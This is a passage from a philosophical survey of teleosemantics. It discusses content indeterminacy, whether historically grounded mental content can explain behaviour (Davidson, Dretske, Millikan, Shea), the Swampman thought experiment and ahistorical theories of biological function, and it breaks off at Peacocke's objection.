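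Indeterminacy between properties that occur together seems less of a problem for people than for the frog. If Joan sees a speck in her salad, she may take it for a fly, then look more closely and decide that it is a raisin. She gives up the belief that it is a fly but still thinks that it is small and dark. These two beliefs guide different actions and respond to different evidence, so they can have different histories of success, whereas the frog has only one state for both purposes. Joan's change of mind shows that her beliefs differ in content, but it does not by itself show what the content of each one is.

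Chains of effects are harder to dismiss, because human desires have them too. Fodor asks whether selection for protecting the young favoured a concern for the children or a concern for the parents' genes, since protecting the children also spread the genes. Papineau's appeal to specific functions supports the more plausible answer, concern for the children, because their safety comes earlier in the chain. But a parent's desire has even earlier effects, such as making her pick up a crying child, and philosophers disagree about whether specific functions remove all of the indeterminacy. A parent can want her child to be safe when she is too far away to pick him up, which gives some reason to treat wanting him to be safe and wanting to pick him up as different desires.

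In a 2013 paper, Rosenberg treats Fodor's argument as valid but denies its premise that thoughts have determinate contents, in people as well as frogs. Fodor accepts that premise and thinks Darwinian selection could not have produced such contents, so he rejects the Darwinian account. Rosenberg keeps the account because he thinks natural selection is the only process that could produce even the appearance of purpose. He welcomes giving up determinate contents because it would free neuroscience from having to explain something that does not exist.

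Anyone who accepts the replies to Fodor doesn't have to make this choice, because causal facts do separate what selection favoured from what came along with it. The chain of effects supports only a milder indeterminacy, among a few connected candidates. Rosenberg's version is also hard to believe about one's own thoughts. If no thought has a determinate content, then neither does the thought that indeterminacy is everywhere, and it is unclear what someone who accepts his conclusion believes.

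## Can content explain behaviour if no causal law mentions it?

Suppose a frog's state means that there is food in front of it. When the frog snaps, we naturally say it snapped because it took something for food. This explanation faces a problem if content depends on history. Imagine two islands with the same small, dark flies. On one island, frogs that snapped at flies left more offspring because the flies fed them. On the other, the frogs have plenty of other food, and snapping spread because it killed flies that would have bitten and infected them. By coincidence, the frogs on both islands now have identical eyes, nerves and tongues. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers the snap means *food here* on the first island and something like *biting fly here* on the second.

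If someone shows a frog from each island the same fly, both tongues will shoot out in the same way. The difference in content makes no difference to how the frogs move, so a law about their movements seems to have no need to mention content. (Neander's theory gives the two states the same content, but it also relies on history, so a different pair of cases would cause it the same trouble.)

Nobody in this debate doubts that the state causes the snap. The question is whether it does so because of its content. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken just the same if they had meant nothing. If content is like the meaning of her words, Joan's belief makes her call the cat, but not because the belief is about a cat.

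### Davidson on strict laws

There were doubts about content and causal laws before anyone tied content to selection. Davidson defended three principles in 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* states roughly as follows:

1. Some mental events interact causally with physical events.
2. If one event causes another, a strict law covers them. A strict law has no exceptions, though it may give only probabilities.
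3. No strict law allows us to predict or explain mental events.

Davidson defends the third principle by arguing that we cannot work out what people believe without assuming that they are largely rational. If Joan calls "Here, kitty" towards an empty lawn, we suppose that she thinks a cat is hiding in the hedge, because that belief would make her call reasonable. Physics has no such standard of rationality, so Davidson doubts that mental and physical descriptions could correspond closely enough for a strict law to connect them. Defenders of teleosemantics need not give rationality this role. They have their own reason to expect no such laws, because physics does not classify brain states by their histories.

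Davidson made the three principles consistent by holding that every mental event is also a physical event. When Joan decides to switch on a light, her decision is an event in her brain, and under some physical description a strict law connects it with the movement of her finger. But then the decision seems to move her finger only because of its physical properties. The fact that it was a decision to switch on the light seems causally irrelevant, like the meaning of the soprano's words.

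Davidson replied that events cause other events, but not *in virtue of* any of their properties. On his view, asking whether Joan's decision moved her finger as a mental event or as a physical one is like asking whether it did so as described in English or in German. This is hard to accept. In *The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties*, Kistler points out that a red billiard ball sets a white one moving because of its momentum, not its colour. That does not depend on how anyone describes the ball.

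### Laws with exceptions

Kistler also thinks that Davidson asks too much of laws. Most laws have exceptions, so if a property needed a strict law in order to matter, most physical properties would not matter either. Fodor had proposed a weaker requirement in *Making Mind Matter More* (1989). On his view, a property makes a difference if some law makes having it sufficient for the effect, and the law may hold only when other things are equal. A psychological law of this kind might be:

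*If someone wants x, believes that she can get x by doing y, and judges y best all things considered, then, other things being equal, she will intend to do y and will do it for that reason.*

Joan wants the cat indoors and believes that calling will bring it in. She might still fail to call because she has lost her voice or the telephone rings. But if nothing like that happens, her belief and desire are enough to make her call, and Fodor thinks it would be unreasonable to require more.

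The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reports the objection that "other things being equal" may make the law trivial, leaving only the claim that people do what they have reason to do except when they don't. This isn't a serious problem if we can identify the interfering factors independently, as we often can with a lost voice or a ringing telephone. Fodor himself raises a more serious worry, that the law may hold only because beliefs depend on physical states that do all the causing.

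If content depends on history, Dretske's comparison of beliefs with coins in a vending machine strengthens this worry. A quarter is a quarter because a United States mint made it, but the machine responds only to a coin's size, weight and metal.

| What someone puts in | Did the mint make it? | Right size, weight and metal? | Does the machine accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary quarter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
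| A perfect counterfeit | No | Yes | Yes |
| A badly bent quarter | Yes | No | No |
| A button | No | No | No |

"Vending machines accept quarters, other things being equal" is a legitimate law with exceptions. Yet whether the machine accepts a coin depends only on what is listed in the third column of the table. A property can therefore appear in a law of this kind without making any difference itself, just because it usually accompanies a property that does. The frogs on the two islands are like the quarter and the perfect counterfeit.

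One response is to look for a *narrow content* that physical duplicates must share, and to use it to explain behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a sceptical comparison with the claim that a quarter and a perfect counterfeit share a "narrow value", where it is hard to see what this value could be or how it would resemble real value. The frogs' narrow content could not be about food or biting flies, and it is not obvious that it could be true or false.

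### How a rat learns to press a lever

Dretske's (2004) solution, in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, is to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause is an event that comes before the effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause is what made the triggering cause produce that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers a movement of the cursor, but the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor rather than, for example, turning up the volume.

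To see how this might apply to content, imagine a rat in a cage with a lamp and a lever. The lever delivers food when the lamp is on and does nothing when it is off. Light from the lamp puts the rat's brain into a state C. At first C has little to do with the lever, and the rat presses it on only one in ten of the occasions when C occurs. Suppose that every rewarded press closes a fifth of the gap between *p*, the probability that C leads to a press, and certainty:

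p′ = p + 0.2(1 − p).

The probability rises from 0.10 to 0.28 after one reward, about 0.71 after five and about 0.90 after ten. When the lamp comes on now, C occurs and the rat usually presses the lever.

Dretske accepts that C triggers the muscles only through its electrical and chemical properties. But that doesn't explain why C leads to pressing rather than, say, grooming. C leads to pressing because it occurred when the lamp was on, and pressing then brought food. If C had occurred at random, fewer presses would have brought food and the connection would have grown more slowly. So the fact that C indicated that the lamp was on helps explain why learning recruited it to cause pressing. On Dretske's theory, learning also gives C the function of indicating that the lamp is on, and C thereby comes to represent this.

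He also distinguishes behaviour from bodily movement. The rat's behaviour is the whole process in which C causes its paw to move. C's chemistry explains the paw's movement and C's content explains the behaviour, so the two explanations do not compete.

The vending machine fits this pattern too. Whether a coin came from the mint has no effect on how the machine handles it. But manufacturers built the machine to accept things of a certain size, weight and metal because nearly all such things are quarters. If most of them had been worthless tokens, the manufacturers would have built it differently. So a property can help to explain why a system is built as it is, even if it makes no difference to how the system is triggered.

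Dretske limits this account to learned behaviour. Natural selection explains why frogs in general have nerves that connect a certain visual state to snapping, but an individual frog does not have this connection because of what its own visual state indicates. On his view, the content of an innate state therefore does not explain an individual's behaviour in the way that the content of a learned state does. His restriction fits Sober's claim that selection does not explain why a particular zebra has stripes.

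### What did the wiring?

Kim and other philosophers criticised this proposal soon after Dretske published it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two main difficulties. One is that the rat's brain seems sensitive only to what happens inside it. The connection between C and the paw grows stronger because of local electrical and chemical events, and would have grown just as strong if those events had occurred without any lamp. Kim's exclusion argument applies to this change as much as to the paw's movement, because the change presumably has a complete physical cause too.

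Dretske can answer that the local events depended on what was happening outside, since they would not have occurred without the lamp and the food. This seems right, because a remote cause that acts through a nearer one is still a cause. But it supports only the claim that the lamp and the food were causes, not the claim that C's *indicating* something was a further cause.

The other difficulty is that the learning is already over when the rat presses the lever today. If a surgeon had given another rat the same connection, that rat would press the lever too. Last year's programming helps explain why the cursor moves today, but only through the computer's present state. Yet we usually think that Joan's belief matters when she calls the cat, not just that something about it mattered when she was learning. Allen's suggestion that content helps explain how a signal came to trigger a movement is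 compatible with this objection, because he doesn't require content to act again each time.

People also do things they have never learned to do. If Joan hears for the first time that her cat is on the neighbour's roof, she may fetch a ladder, even though no history of rewards connects this belief with fetching ladders. Dretske could say that the belief consists of concepts with their own histories of learning, but then no simple story like the rat's explains why this belief leads to this movement.

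Frank Hofmann and Peter Schulte argued in 2014 that Dretske had misidentified the structuring causes. In their view, his account requires him to distinguish meanings so finely that the result is deeply counterintuitive. They argue that even these finely divided meanings are worse candidates for structuring causes than facts about what a state carries information about. For example, in the rat's case, C gets its *function* of indicating something from the learning, so it cannot have had that function before the learning began. Finally, they argue that the real structuring causes are facts about what occurred together, rather than facts about information.

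To illustrate the last step, suppose that a second rat's lever delivers food on only half of the occasions when the lamp is on, but by luck each of the rat's first ten presses brings food. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024. The connection in its brain is then exactly as strong as the first rat's, although its lamp is a much poorer sign that pressing will bring food. In both rats, ten joint occurrences of C and a successful press strengthened the connection. The lamp's reliability explains why such runs are common in one kind of cage and rare in the other, but it was not an additional cause of learning in either rat.

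These objections seem to defeat Dretske's claim that meaning is itself a structuring cause, but not the weaker claim that we can learn something about C's causes from its content. If we know that C represents a condition in which pressing the lever brings food, we know what sort of past events connected C to the lever.

### Explaining by what is normal

In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan says that having a function is a causally impotent fact about a thing. Because she thinks that what a thought is about depends on functions, and so on history, she concludes that reasons are not, as such, causes.

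Millikan also denies that psychology's central task is to find laws. Bigger fish eat most little fish, but a biologist who studies how little fish live will describe how they escape. Similarly, the function of our belief-forming systems is to produce true beliefs, but it is not a law that our beliefs are true. She allows that rationality might be a norm for human thought even though people often reason badly, provided that good reasoning helped our ancestors often enough and simpler mechanisms limited the damage when reasoning failed.

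She gives three reasons for thinking that laws with exceptions will not help. First, some members of a functional category are defective, like diseased hearts. Second, many functions are performed successfully only rarely, so the exceptions would outnumber the cases that fit the law. Third, different things perform the same function under different conditions. A bat can catch a silent mosquito in the dark, but a person cannot. "Other things being equal" requires background conditions to stay the same across cases, but here they would have to vary. The only law that could cover both bats and people would be that each can catch mosquitoes in whatever circumstances it needs. This would be empty, because almost anything can bring about almost anything in specially arranged circumstances.

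The last reason rules out a law about all creatures that have reasons, but not a law about human beings. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan accepts that kinds with a shared history support generalisations that have exceptions, and argues that human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences. Fodor could accept that, since a law about people would be enough to cover Joan's case.

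Millikan proposes *normalizing explanations*, a term she takes from Philip Pettit, in place of laws. These explanations show that an event is part of the proper working of some system, or a departure from it. For example, the dishes are clean because they have been through the dishwasher. In a more complicated case, a washing machine stops filling too early because someone put the soap in the tub instead of the dispenser, and the rising suds tripped the switch that cuts off the water. Millikan remarks that it would be natural to say the machine *thought* it was full. The switch is supposed to adjust the machine to a certain condition, which did not hold. She thinks that beliefs adjust people to the world in a similar way, though explicit human beliefs do so by taking part in inferences.

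This explains Joan's call by placing it in a pattern. Her belief adjusts what she does to where the cat is, her desire has the function of bringing the cat indoors, and the call is how the two work together when all goes well. The explanation need not be predictive. Millikan thinks we mostly predict people from their habits and local custom, and do badly without these. Friends who lose each other at a crowded fair often fail to guess where the other will look. But she seems to underrate how much we can predict from beliefs. If someone tells Joan that the cat has moved to the front garden, we can expect her to go to the front door even if we have never seen her do so. Such predictions don't show that content is a cause, since a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

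We can still learn about causes from normalizing explanations. A doctor may explain why a man shakes by naming his syndrome, even though nobody yet knows how it produces the shaking. Similarly, an appeal to reasons can point towards a physical explanation without giving it. We learn less about the physical process when the system could be built in many ways. Can-openers work on many different principles, so we learn little about how John got the can open from being told that he found a can-opener. Millikan answers that we still learn something about the history. If a cat purrs because it has an organ for purring, then the purrs of earlier cats are among the causes of this one. That explains why cats have such an organ, but not why this cat is purring now and was silent a minute ago.

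### The same movement, a different behaviour

Millikan would also reject how the two-islands example describes behaviour. She grants that one can give sufficient causes of a movement without mentioning the animal's relation to distant things. But she thinks a movement matters to biology only because it changes the animal's relation to its surroundings, much as the shape of a lower jaw matters to a dentist mainly because of how it fits the upper jaw and the teeth. On this view, the frogs make the same movement but do different things, since one is catching food and the other is getting rid of a pest.

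If we describe what the frogs do in this way, a difference in content goes with a difference in behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a worry about such moves. If a snap counts as an attempt to catch food partly because a state about food caused it, it is no surprise that a state about food explains it. The link may come from how we describe the snap, and the nerves alone may still cause it. Buller, in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, also argues that Millikan misinterprets the role of the environment in explanations by adaptation. He thinks these explanations are consistent with individualism, which here means classifying psychological states without reference to an individual's surroundings.

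### Success and failure

Shea offers something for content to explain that isn't built into the description of a movement in quite this way. On his account, correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds, and misrepresentation explains why it fails. His simple device, which travels along a line to a power source, shows how. Suppose that the power source is at 10, that *e* is the error in the register for the device's own position, and that *d* is the error in the register for the position of the power source. The device stops when the two registers have the same value. If *x* is its true position, this happens when

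x + e = 10 + d, or x = 10 + d − e.

If the device overestimates its own position by 1, it stops at 9, as before, but if it overestimates the position of the power source by 2, it stops at 12. If it overestimates both by 1, the errors cancel and it reaches the power source by luck.

An engineer could explain each stop by describing the circuits, without calling any register correct or incorrect. But a second device might have different circuits and also reach the power source when its registers are correct and miss it when one is wrong. Content lets us state what the two devices' successes have in common. It also relates what happens inside the devices to what is outside them, which a description of the circuits alone does not do.

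In this explanation, history determines which stopping place counts as success, and therefore which offsets count as errors, but it doesn't help to move the device. If a stray spark had set the target register of a new device to 10, that device would also travel to the power source, though on Shea's theory its arrival would not yet count as a success. Whether a register currently matches the world, however, does affect where the device stops.

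Critics doubt that this makes content indispensable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Rupert has questioned Shea's view of what representations explain, and that Egan has questioned the usefulness of the explanations. The equation above would predict the same stopping places if we called *d* and *e* offsets instead of errors. Calling them errors adds only that 10 is where the device is supposed to stop, which is useful for explaining why the device failed but unnecessary for predicting where it will stop.

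### Populations and individuals

Another objection is that natural selection is the wrong sort of thing to explain how an individual works. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, points out that selection explains how populations change, whereas it is individuals who perceive, believe and make mistakes. Someone under the influence of a drug may fail to recognise the plant on her own balcony. The difference between today and yesterday is the drug, since her ancestors are the same on both days. Biologists call it the phylogeny fallacy to answer a question about how an individual develops or works with facts about how its population evolved. Rama argues that theories based on selection face an explanatory gap here, and reports that Mark Bickhard reached a similar conclusion when he called such theories causally epiphenomenal at the level of the individual. ("Epiphenomenal"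 means having no effects.)

In the plant example, the drug explains why she went into the wrong state. History is supposed to explain why that state is *wrong*, and it can do this without having changed overnight. A theory of content that uses history only to explain why a state is wrong does not commit the fallacy.

Rama also argues that selection cannot distinguish beliefs from hands, because hands evolved by natural selection too but are not about anything. That is true, but Millikan's producers and consumers and Shea's exploitable relations depend partly on how an individual is organised, which biologists can study without knowing its ancestry. Learning weakens the objection further, because the events that connected C to the lever happened to the rat itself, not to a population.

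However, Rama is right that a history of selection is not an additional mechanism in the brain. In the doctoral dissertation *Teleological functionalism* (1997), McIntosh prefers to base content on functions in Cummins's sense, partly because this makes it less mysterious how content could have effects. A familiar problem with this approach is that malfunction is hard to explain in terms of such functions.

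### Does content inherit the causal standing of abilities?

Vicente argues that functional properties are causes, but even if this is right, it does not directly follow that content is a cause too. The frog's counterpart to the heart's ability to pump is its visual state's ability to guide the tongue towards food. This ability could help to explain both a present snap and the spread of such states among the frog's ancestors. But on a selectionist theory, content depends on what the state is *for*, which is a result of selection. Frogs from the two islands have states with the same abilities but different contents. Three positions therefore remain.

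The bleakest view is that content explains nothing. Stephen Stich concluded from considerations like these that a scientific psychology has no use for it. But the frogs on the two islands show only that content can differ where movement does not. Content could still explain other things, such as why a device missed its target. Anyone who says content explains nothing must also treat "Joan called the cat because she believed it was in the garden" as false or as a mere manner of speaking, even though explanations of this kind are among the most useful we have.

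Another possibility is that content explains behaviour without causing it. Macdonald and Macdonald, in *How to be Psychologically Relevant*, distinguish causation, which relates particular events such as Joan's coming to believe something and her calling, from explanation by reasons. On this view, Joan's belief is a state of her brain that causes the call, and we learn from its content what would make the call succeed and what sort of history produced such states. Dretske would have objected, because he thought beliefs had to be causally relevant to explain anything. But an explanation can cite causes without making content one of them. Earlier snaps, rewards and purrs were causes, and content gives us information about them.

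The remaining option is to call content a cause in a looser sense. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer proposed in 1987 that the fact that event *a* has property F *brings about* the fact that event *b* has property G if the following conditions hold:

1. *a* causes *b*.
2. *a* has F and *b* has G.
3. If *a* had not had F, *b* would not have had G.
4. *a*'s having F and *b*'s having G are logically and metaphysically independent.

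Joan's belief seems to pass this test. If it had not been a belief that the cat was in the garden, that would probably be because she had looked out and seen an empty lawn. Her brain would then have been in a different state, and she would not have called. We do not evaluate this claim by imagining a Joan with the same brain but different ancestors.

A critic can insist that we imagine keeping all the physical properties of Joan's brain and changing only the content of her belief, in which case she will still make the same sounds. LePore and Loewer reply that this stricter test would make the physical properties irrelevant too, because if we keep her belief and change only its physical properties, she will still call, other things being equal. Louise Antony objects that on Davidson's view, nobody can say what Joan's belief would have caused without its physical properties. Their reply is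 also weaker when content depends on history. Changing the history while keeping the physical make-up never changes a movement, but changing the physical make-up while keeping the content often does, as when nerve damage leaves a frog unable to move its tongue.

In the looser sense of "cause", the fact that a mint made the quarter also helps to cause the machine to accept it. If the object had not been a quarter, it would probably have been a button or a foreign coin, and the machine would have rejected it. Some philosophers will reject the looser sense for this reason, but others will accept it, since people do say that the machine worked because they put in a quarter. Tyler Burge and others go further and hold that our best causal explanations are our guide to what the causes are, so content is causally relevant if psychologists successfully cite it. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that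 this might show that content is relevant, but it doesn't explain how a property that depends on the past could be.

It seems better to say that content explains behaviour without causing it, because this keeps what is right in Dretske's, Millikan's and Shea's accounts and does not require content to make anything happen. But the disagreement with those who prefer the looser sense of "cause" is partly verbal. Both sides can accept that Joan would not have called if she had not had the belief, and that the frogs from the two islands would snap in exactly the same way.

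## Does the account attribute content to the right things?

The frogs on the two islands move in the same way, but their states have different contents because their ancestors lived differently. If content depends on history like this, a creature with no history should have states with no content, however sensibly it behaves. Davidson imagined such a creature in 1987, and *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996) begins with his description. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

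Davidson denied that Swampman would have thoughts. He argued that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends because it never met them. His theory ties content to a person's past dealings with things and doesn't involve selection. In 1984 Millikan had described a similar accidental double and denied that it would have beliefs or hopes, because it had the wrong evolutionary history. Many philosophers find both verdicts hard to believe and treat Swampman as a counterexample to any theory that makes content depend on the past.

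### What Swampman has and lacks

Swampman has everything about Davidson that depends only on how Davidson's body is arranged at that moment.

| | Davidson | Swampman at his first moment |
|---|---|---|
| The same brain structure and chemistry | Yes | Yes |
| The same tendencies to move and speak when light and sound reach him | Yes | Yes |
| A heart that is able to pump blood | Yes | Yes |
| A heart that has the function of pumping blood | Yes | No |
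| Past dealings with friends, words and cats | Yes | No |
| States that are true or false, on a selectionist theory | Yes | No |

Millikan adds that Swampman has no parents and no native language. He is neither tall nor short, because these words compare a creature with others of its group, and he has no group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he does have narrow content, if that is whatever physical duplicates must share. The disagreement is about whether any of his states is true or false in the ordinary sense.

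Some selectionist theories would let Swampman acquire functions or content after his first moment. On Garson's theory, his synapses could acquire functions by competing with one another. Shea counts outcomes that have helped an individual to survive, so a day of finding food might be enough to give some of Swampman's states content. Millikan, however, holds that reference requires the right evolutionary history as well as the right personal one, so on her view learning alone would not be enough.

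But most people intuitively think that Swampman has thoughts from the start. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, allows that we may doubt whether his own swamp double could think about Papineau's wife or Nelson's Column. Still, it seems odd to deny that the double could notice that the water he is standing in is wet and the bank looks dry.

### Is Swampman like fake water?

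Millikan and Neander reply that this intuition is natural but false. They compare Swampman with XYZ, an imaginary liquid that Putnam introduced in the 1970s. XYZ looks and tastes like water and fills rivers, but has a different chemical composition. People in 1700 would have called it water, and many philosophers think they would have been wrong, because water is H₂O. Similarly, they argue, Swampman shows all the signs by which we recognise thought but lacks the history that makes something a thought. Neander also explains why the intuition is so strong. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye results from selection, so we are used to inferring a thing's function from how it looks, and this habit misleads us in an imaginary case.

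The comparison works only if there is some reason to think that history is to thought what H₂O is to water. Millikan's reason comes from her account of real kinds, which are groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can reliably generalise about them. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs inherit copies of the same ancestors' genes and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Davidson and Joan belong to the human kind for the same sort of reason. Davidson and Swampman also form a kind, united by their identical inner structure, but it probably has only two members. It doesn't follow that Joan and Swampman belong to any kind together. We can infer that Swampman salivates reflexively, because people do and he matches one of them. But people in general have no causal connection to Swampman that would let one science cover both.

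This shows that Swampman isn't human, but it doesn't yet show that he has no thoughts, since an octopus isn't human either. If people and octopuses can both represent things, common ancestry is unlikely to be what unites creatures that represent things.

Schulte raised a related difficulty in 2020. Water covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but nobody thinks this is what makes it water. Being H₂O is a better candidate because it explains how water behaves. A history of selection doesn't seem to explain how a mental state behaves now, because Swampman's states behave in the same way without one.

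Papineau answers that a kind's essence has to explain why certain features go together across its instances, which is different from explaining how each instance comes to have them. Swallows, dragonflies and insect-eating bats all have keen senses, swoop well and have large mouths or beaks. They did not inherit these features from one insect-eating ancestor. They share them because selection favoured catching insects in the air in each case. Papineau thinks that representation is a kind of this sort, and he lists five features that usually occur together:

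- One part of the system responds to an inner state with behaviour that suits some distant condition.
- The system has a range of such states for a range of related conditions.
- It can produce each state in response to many different stimuli.
- It reaches the states that guide behaviour by way of intermediate ones.
- Learning adjusts what triggers the states and what they trigger.

These features have evolved together many times, and Papineau thinks the common cause is selection for fitting behaviour to circumstances. He therefore identifies representation with having a history of such selection and concludes that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent".

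The argument explains why history matters to the kind, but it may not exclude Swampman. Papineau holds that nothing is an aerial insectivore unless selection shaped it to be one. But if lightning produced a perfect swallow that lived on flies, it would be strange to deny that it was an insectivore. The usual cause of a set of features need not be part of what it takes to have them.

Millikan has a better argument for the same verdict, about what Swampman's thoughts would be *about*. Suppose one of his states is about Davidson's wife because he is disposed to go into it when he sees her. He will sometimes go into it by mistake, for example when he sees her sister in the garden. We therefore have to consider how he would respond in other situations, and it is hard to say which ones count. He would not respond to her if she wore a clever disguise, and he would respond to her double. We might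 count only normal conditions, but Millikan argues that conditions are normal only relative to a group or a past, and Swampman has neither. This is the disjunction problem again, and Swampman's defenders have to identify the right conditions without using history.

### Does the theory concern only the actual world?

In 2001 Papineau had defended a different reply, that the intuition might be true but would not matter. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, he says that the graduate student Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen prompted it by asking whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. If they have no beliefs or desires, they have no plans for us to frustrate. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that cows and pigs are presumably conscious too, and most people think it acceptable to kill them painlessly.

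David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had made a similar point about medicine. In their example, surgeons can restore lost beliefs with silicon implants. One night a perfect copy of an implant forms by chance in the laboratory, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant had no history of selection.

Papineau replied by distinguishing the role of a belief from whatever fills that role. The role consists of what everyday thought associates with beliefs, such as their typical causes and effects. Teleosemantics claims only that states with histories of selection fill this role in the actual world. We care about the role, so we would rightly care about Swamppeople, just as someone dying of thirst would happily drink XYZ. Our concern for Swamppeople would not count against teleosemantics, just as drinking XYZ would not count against the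 claim that water is H2O. Papineau allowed that Swamppeople would threaten the theory if enough of them actually existed.

Critics have raised several objections to this reply. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious does not help, because the same objection can be made with real organisms. Miguel Ángel Sebastián thinks the objection requires only that, for all we know, such cases could exist. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson replied that the theory now looks like a version of functionalism, which defines beliefs by their causal role, with a remark about selection added.

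Schulte's objection is the most damaging. If representing something *is* having a state with a certain history, then no possible creature could represent anything without that history, just as there could be no water without H₂O. So anyone who allows that a merely possible Swampman could have beliefs has given up the claim about what representation is. Papineau now agrees that Swampman would not represent, and thinks it was a mistake to frame the question in terms of roles and what fills them. A brain state may carry a belief, but having the belief is a further property that involves a relation to the condition that would make the belief true.

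Even so, part of the earlier reply may still hold. Someone who denies that Swampman has beliefs can still say that killing him would be wrong because what matters morally is how he functions now.

### Would Swampman be conscious?

Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on the physical state of his body at that moment. If so, Swampman is conscious as soon as he forms. Suppose he sees a red flower and has the same sensation Davidson would. It then presumably seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state with content.

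Defenders of the historical view can respond in two ways. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, so he could deny that Swampman has the sensation. Neander and Papineau instead deny that consciousness requires content. On their view, Swampman could have the sensation even if nothing in him represented the flower as red.

Both answers are consistent, but they make the historical view harder to accept. It is fairly easy to accept that Swampman's heart has no function, because everyone agrees that it pumps. It is much harder to accept that he feels just as Davidson would, yet nothing seems to him to be the case.

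### Functions without selection

If Swampman has thoughts, one could still base content on functions by denying that functions require selection. According to Bence Nanay's modal theory, a trait has the function of doing something, roughly, if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Nanay applies this to the representations that guide action most directly. Such a state represents a condition if carrying information about that condition would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman can therefore represent an alligator in the swamp as soon as he exists. A heart that cannot pump also keeps its function, since pumping would still help. But a frog would presumably do even better if its state carried the information that a fly was free of disease, so this rough version seems to bring back the overly specific contents that troubled Millikan's theory.

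Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, by which they mean survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On Piccinini's account of the senses, a state represents a condition if whatever produces the state has the function of making it carry information about that condition, and the state can guide behaviour with respect to that condition.

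Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start from systems that keep themselves going. A candle flame stays hot enough to vaporise more wax and draws in the oxygen it needs, so it helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence. But a flame has no parts with distinct jobs, and so no functions. On their account, a trait has a function if and only if

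1. it contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system,
2. that organisation produces and maintains the trait, and
3. the system produces different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

A heart keeps the blood moving, and without circulation the rest of the body could not survive or keep the heart alive. Oxygen is useful to the body but has no function there, because the body doesn't make it. When a heart fails, it no longer meets the first condition, and Mossio and colleagues call it dysfunctional by comparison with the kind of organisation such bodies have. Their account has more difficulty with reproduction, because sperm do nothing to maintain the animal that makes them. They suggest that sperm help to maintain a larger system of successive generations, but acknowledge that nobody has yet developed a theory of such systems.

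The details of these theories give some support to the title of Garson's 2019 paper, *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*. Maley and Piccinini allow the population in which a contribution is regular to extend into the past. The second condition of the organisational account also takes time to meet. Lightning made Swampman's heart, so at the first moment his body has neither produced nor maintained it. Within minutes, though, his body will have kept the heart supplied with oxygen. This history is very short and involves no selection, so Garson could be right and Swampman could still have functions soon after he appears.

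The two sides argued about selection in posts on the Brains Blog in 2024. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, describe a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. They think the mutation clearly has a function at once, before selection has favoured it. Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, in *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, answer that most mutations modify a trait that already has a function. When a flat patch of light-sensitive cells first became folded, it could also detect the direction of light, which they consider a lucky bonus until selection favoured it. If a new ability really came from nowhere, they say, it would not be *supposed* to do anything.

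The main objection in Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi's *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)* concerns the word "regular". If pneumonia spread until hardly anyone's lungs worked properly, supplying oxygen would no longer be a regular contribution, so it seems that lungs would lose their function and could not be malfunctioning. Requiring regularity also seems to count the wrong effects as functions. At most one sperm in 300 million fertilises an egg, yet fertilising eggs is the function of sperm. Heart sounds often help doctors save lives, but producing them is not a function of the heart.

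Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, reply that the relevant question is how a trait contributes when it does contribute. Very few sperm contribute to reproduction, but those that do nearly always do so by fertilising an egg. Lungs would keep their function in a pandemic, because supplying oxygen is how they would help if they helped at all. Dong and Piccinini also suggest that a contribution might be regular enough if natural selection *could* act on it.

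In a comment on that post, Hundertmark says that selection is then inescapable after all. He adds that the definition may now be too generous. It would help if wombs released eggs, and selection could favour this, but releasing eggs is not a function of the womb. If Dong and Piccinini require that some wombs actually release eggs, he thinks the problem about pandemics returns. The objection about wombs is a good one, but whether selection could favour an effect is not a fact about the past, so the suggestion does not make their account historical.

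It is also unclear how much Dong and Piccinini's account would help with Swampman. The account assigns functions to traits of organisms within a reference class. If Swampman belongs to the human class merely because he resembles people, his heart has a function because of what other hearts do. If he belongs to a class of his own, none of his traits has yet made the regular contribution that the account requires for a function.

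### Quarks, tomorrow and a buried phone

People also have thoughts that no process of selection seems able to explain. Peacocke argued in 1992 that theories of this kind might work for thoughts about food, shelter and mates, but not for contents that could not have affected anyone's fitness in a suitably selective way. John, for example, wants to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, but none of his ancestors had phones. People think about tomorrow, which can't have affected anything because it hasn't happened yet. They also think about quarks, which make up protons and neutrons. Quarks affect everything, but because they are everywhere, no animal could gain an advantage by going into some state only when quarks were around.

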